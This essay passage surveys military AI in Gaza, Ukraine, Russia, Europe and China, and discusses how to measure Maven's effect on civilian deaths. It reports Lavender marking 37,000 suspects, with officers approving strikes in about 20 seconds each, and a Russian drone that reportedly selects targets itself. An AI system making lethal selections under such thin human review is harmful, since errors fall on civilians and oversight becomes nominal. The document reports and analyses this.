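The best-documented Israeli system is Lavender, which Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, developed itself. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

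If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Maven's public demonstrations mostly involve objects such as vehicles, which an analyst can check by looking at the picture. A person's membership of an armed group is harder to verify. Lavender also depended on Israel's close surveillance of a small territory whose defenders had no air force. DoD could not easily build a similar system to use against China, however good its models were.

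Ukraine's most useful military AI is much simpler. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, but jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. Ukrainian start-ups sell modules that lock on to the target the pilot has chosen and guide the drone to it without a signal. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 study for CSIS, reported that autonomous guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

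This is some of the best public evidence that AI has a direct military effect, because it measures hits rather than activity, against an enemy that is good at jamming. But it does not come from a controlled trial, and units may save the better drones for clear days and easy targets. The United States has the same technology, and Ukraine's advantage is that its forces have had more practice with it. In 2025 DoD agreed to pay the software company Auterion about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, or about $1,500 each.

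Russia's best-known attack drone with some automatic guidance is the Lancet, built by ZALA, a company in the Kalashnikov group. It carries about 3 kilograms of explosive for roughly 40 kilometres, much like the American Switchblade 600 that DoD bought through Replicator. Investigators have found Nvidia's small Jetson computers in Lancet wreckage. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a newer Russian drone, the V2U, which carried a later Jetson and could reportedly search for and choose targets itself.

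As described, the V2U is more autonomous than the Switchblade, whose operator selects the target. Wreckage is good evidence of which computer a drone carried, but it doesn't show how often the software misidentified targets. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Western chips in Russian weapons. Still, the finding suggests that export controls have not kept Russia from getting the modest computers such drones need.

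The strongest European example is Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur in control and a human pilot in the cockpit. Centaur practised combat beyond visual range, on the third flight against a real Gripen. DARPA had set the same kind of combat as the next goal for its own AI pilots, so Sweden may have been ahead in one public demonstration, although the Americans had flown AI in close-range dogfights almost two years earlier. Saab and Helsing published no score, and both were selling the technology.

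### Chinese parades and drone swarms

China has no comparable recent combat record, so outsiders watch its parades, drills and state television. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, many of them carried on trucks. Seeing the size and shape of this equipment helps analysts estimate its range or payload, but they cannot assess its software or rule out mock-ups from appearance alone.

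Exercises are a little more informative. In one with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers used a robot dog with a rifle on its back. They evidently had a working robot and some idea of how to use it in a street, but they steered it by remote control, so the exercise is weak evidence about AI. The PLA has also sought decision support systems broadly similar to Maven, but requests for such systems are weaker evidence of capability than an exercise result like Scarlet Dragon's.

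Many commentators say that China leads the world in drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate with each other. The claim comes partly from June 2017, when China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together and state media announced a record. That was 16 more than the 103 drones the United States had flown in October 2016, after releasing them from three fighter jets. The comparison is nine years old and covers only the number of drones, not what they could do.

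Light shows have probably strengthened the impression. In October 2025 a Chinese company set a Guinness record with 15,947 drones over the city of Liuyang. Drones in such shows follow pre-planned routes and depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. A military swarm has to change its plan when it loses drones or when a target is not where it was expected.

CCTV reported in January 2026 that one Chinese soldier could control more than 200 drones. In a DARPA exercise in 2021, one operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. The Chinese figure is higher, but the two tests took place more than four years apart and neither involved a real enemy. Swarms used in combat have been far smaller. The Ukrainian company Swarmer told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that units typically used its software with three drones at a time, and sometimes with eight.

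Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, so China could probably build a large swarm faster than anyone else. The demonstrations do not show a similar lead in software that keeps working under jamming, and the public evidence of such software is stronger for Ukraine.

### Measuring AI's contribution

The simplest way to judge AI in war is to compare results before and after a force adopts it, but other things change at the same time. Manson reports that Maven's computer vision reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum estimate of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

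Most of that increase came from the greater number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which affected the rules for strikes. The data therefore don't support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they don't show that it caused any of the increase either.

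A better study would need a record of every strike that noted whether AI had found, checked or ranked the target, how long each step took, what the weapon hit and who died. Analysts could then compare similar strikes with and without AI. Suppose that 2% of strikes without AI hit the wrong thing and that AI halves this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, each group would need:

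7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 strikes

With 13,000 targets, the Iran war would be large enough to compare strikes made with and without AI, provided a reasonable share were made without it. But commanders may use AI for the hardest targets, which would make it look worse than it is. Exercises avoid this problem because organisers can randomly assign teams to use Maven or the older tools and give both groups the same hidden targets to find. They can also let an opponent jam both groups.

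DoD has published no such record for the Iran war, and may not have one. When Airwars asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq, a military spokesperson said the US military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. Some data on results exist. In a report to Congress, DoD accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse.

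Even a perfect record from the war with Iran would be an uncertain guide to a war with China. Iran struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, according to Stanley. China has far more missiles, and could also attack the satellites and radio links that supply Maven with data. Under such attacks, Maven might be much less useful to the United States, or it might matter more because commanders had less time. Ukraine is a better guide to fighting under heavy jamming, but the evidence from there mostly concerns cheap drones over land, and a war over Taiwan would depend heavily on finding ships at sea.
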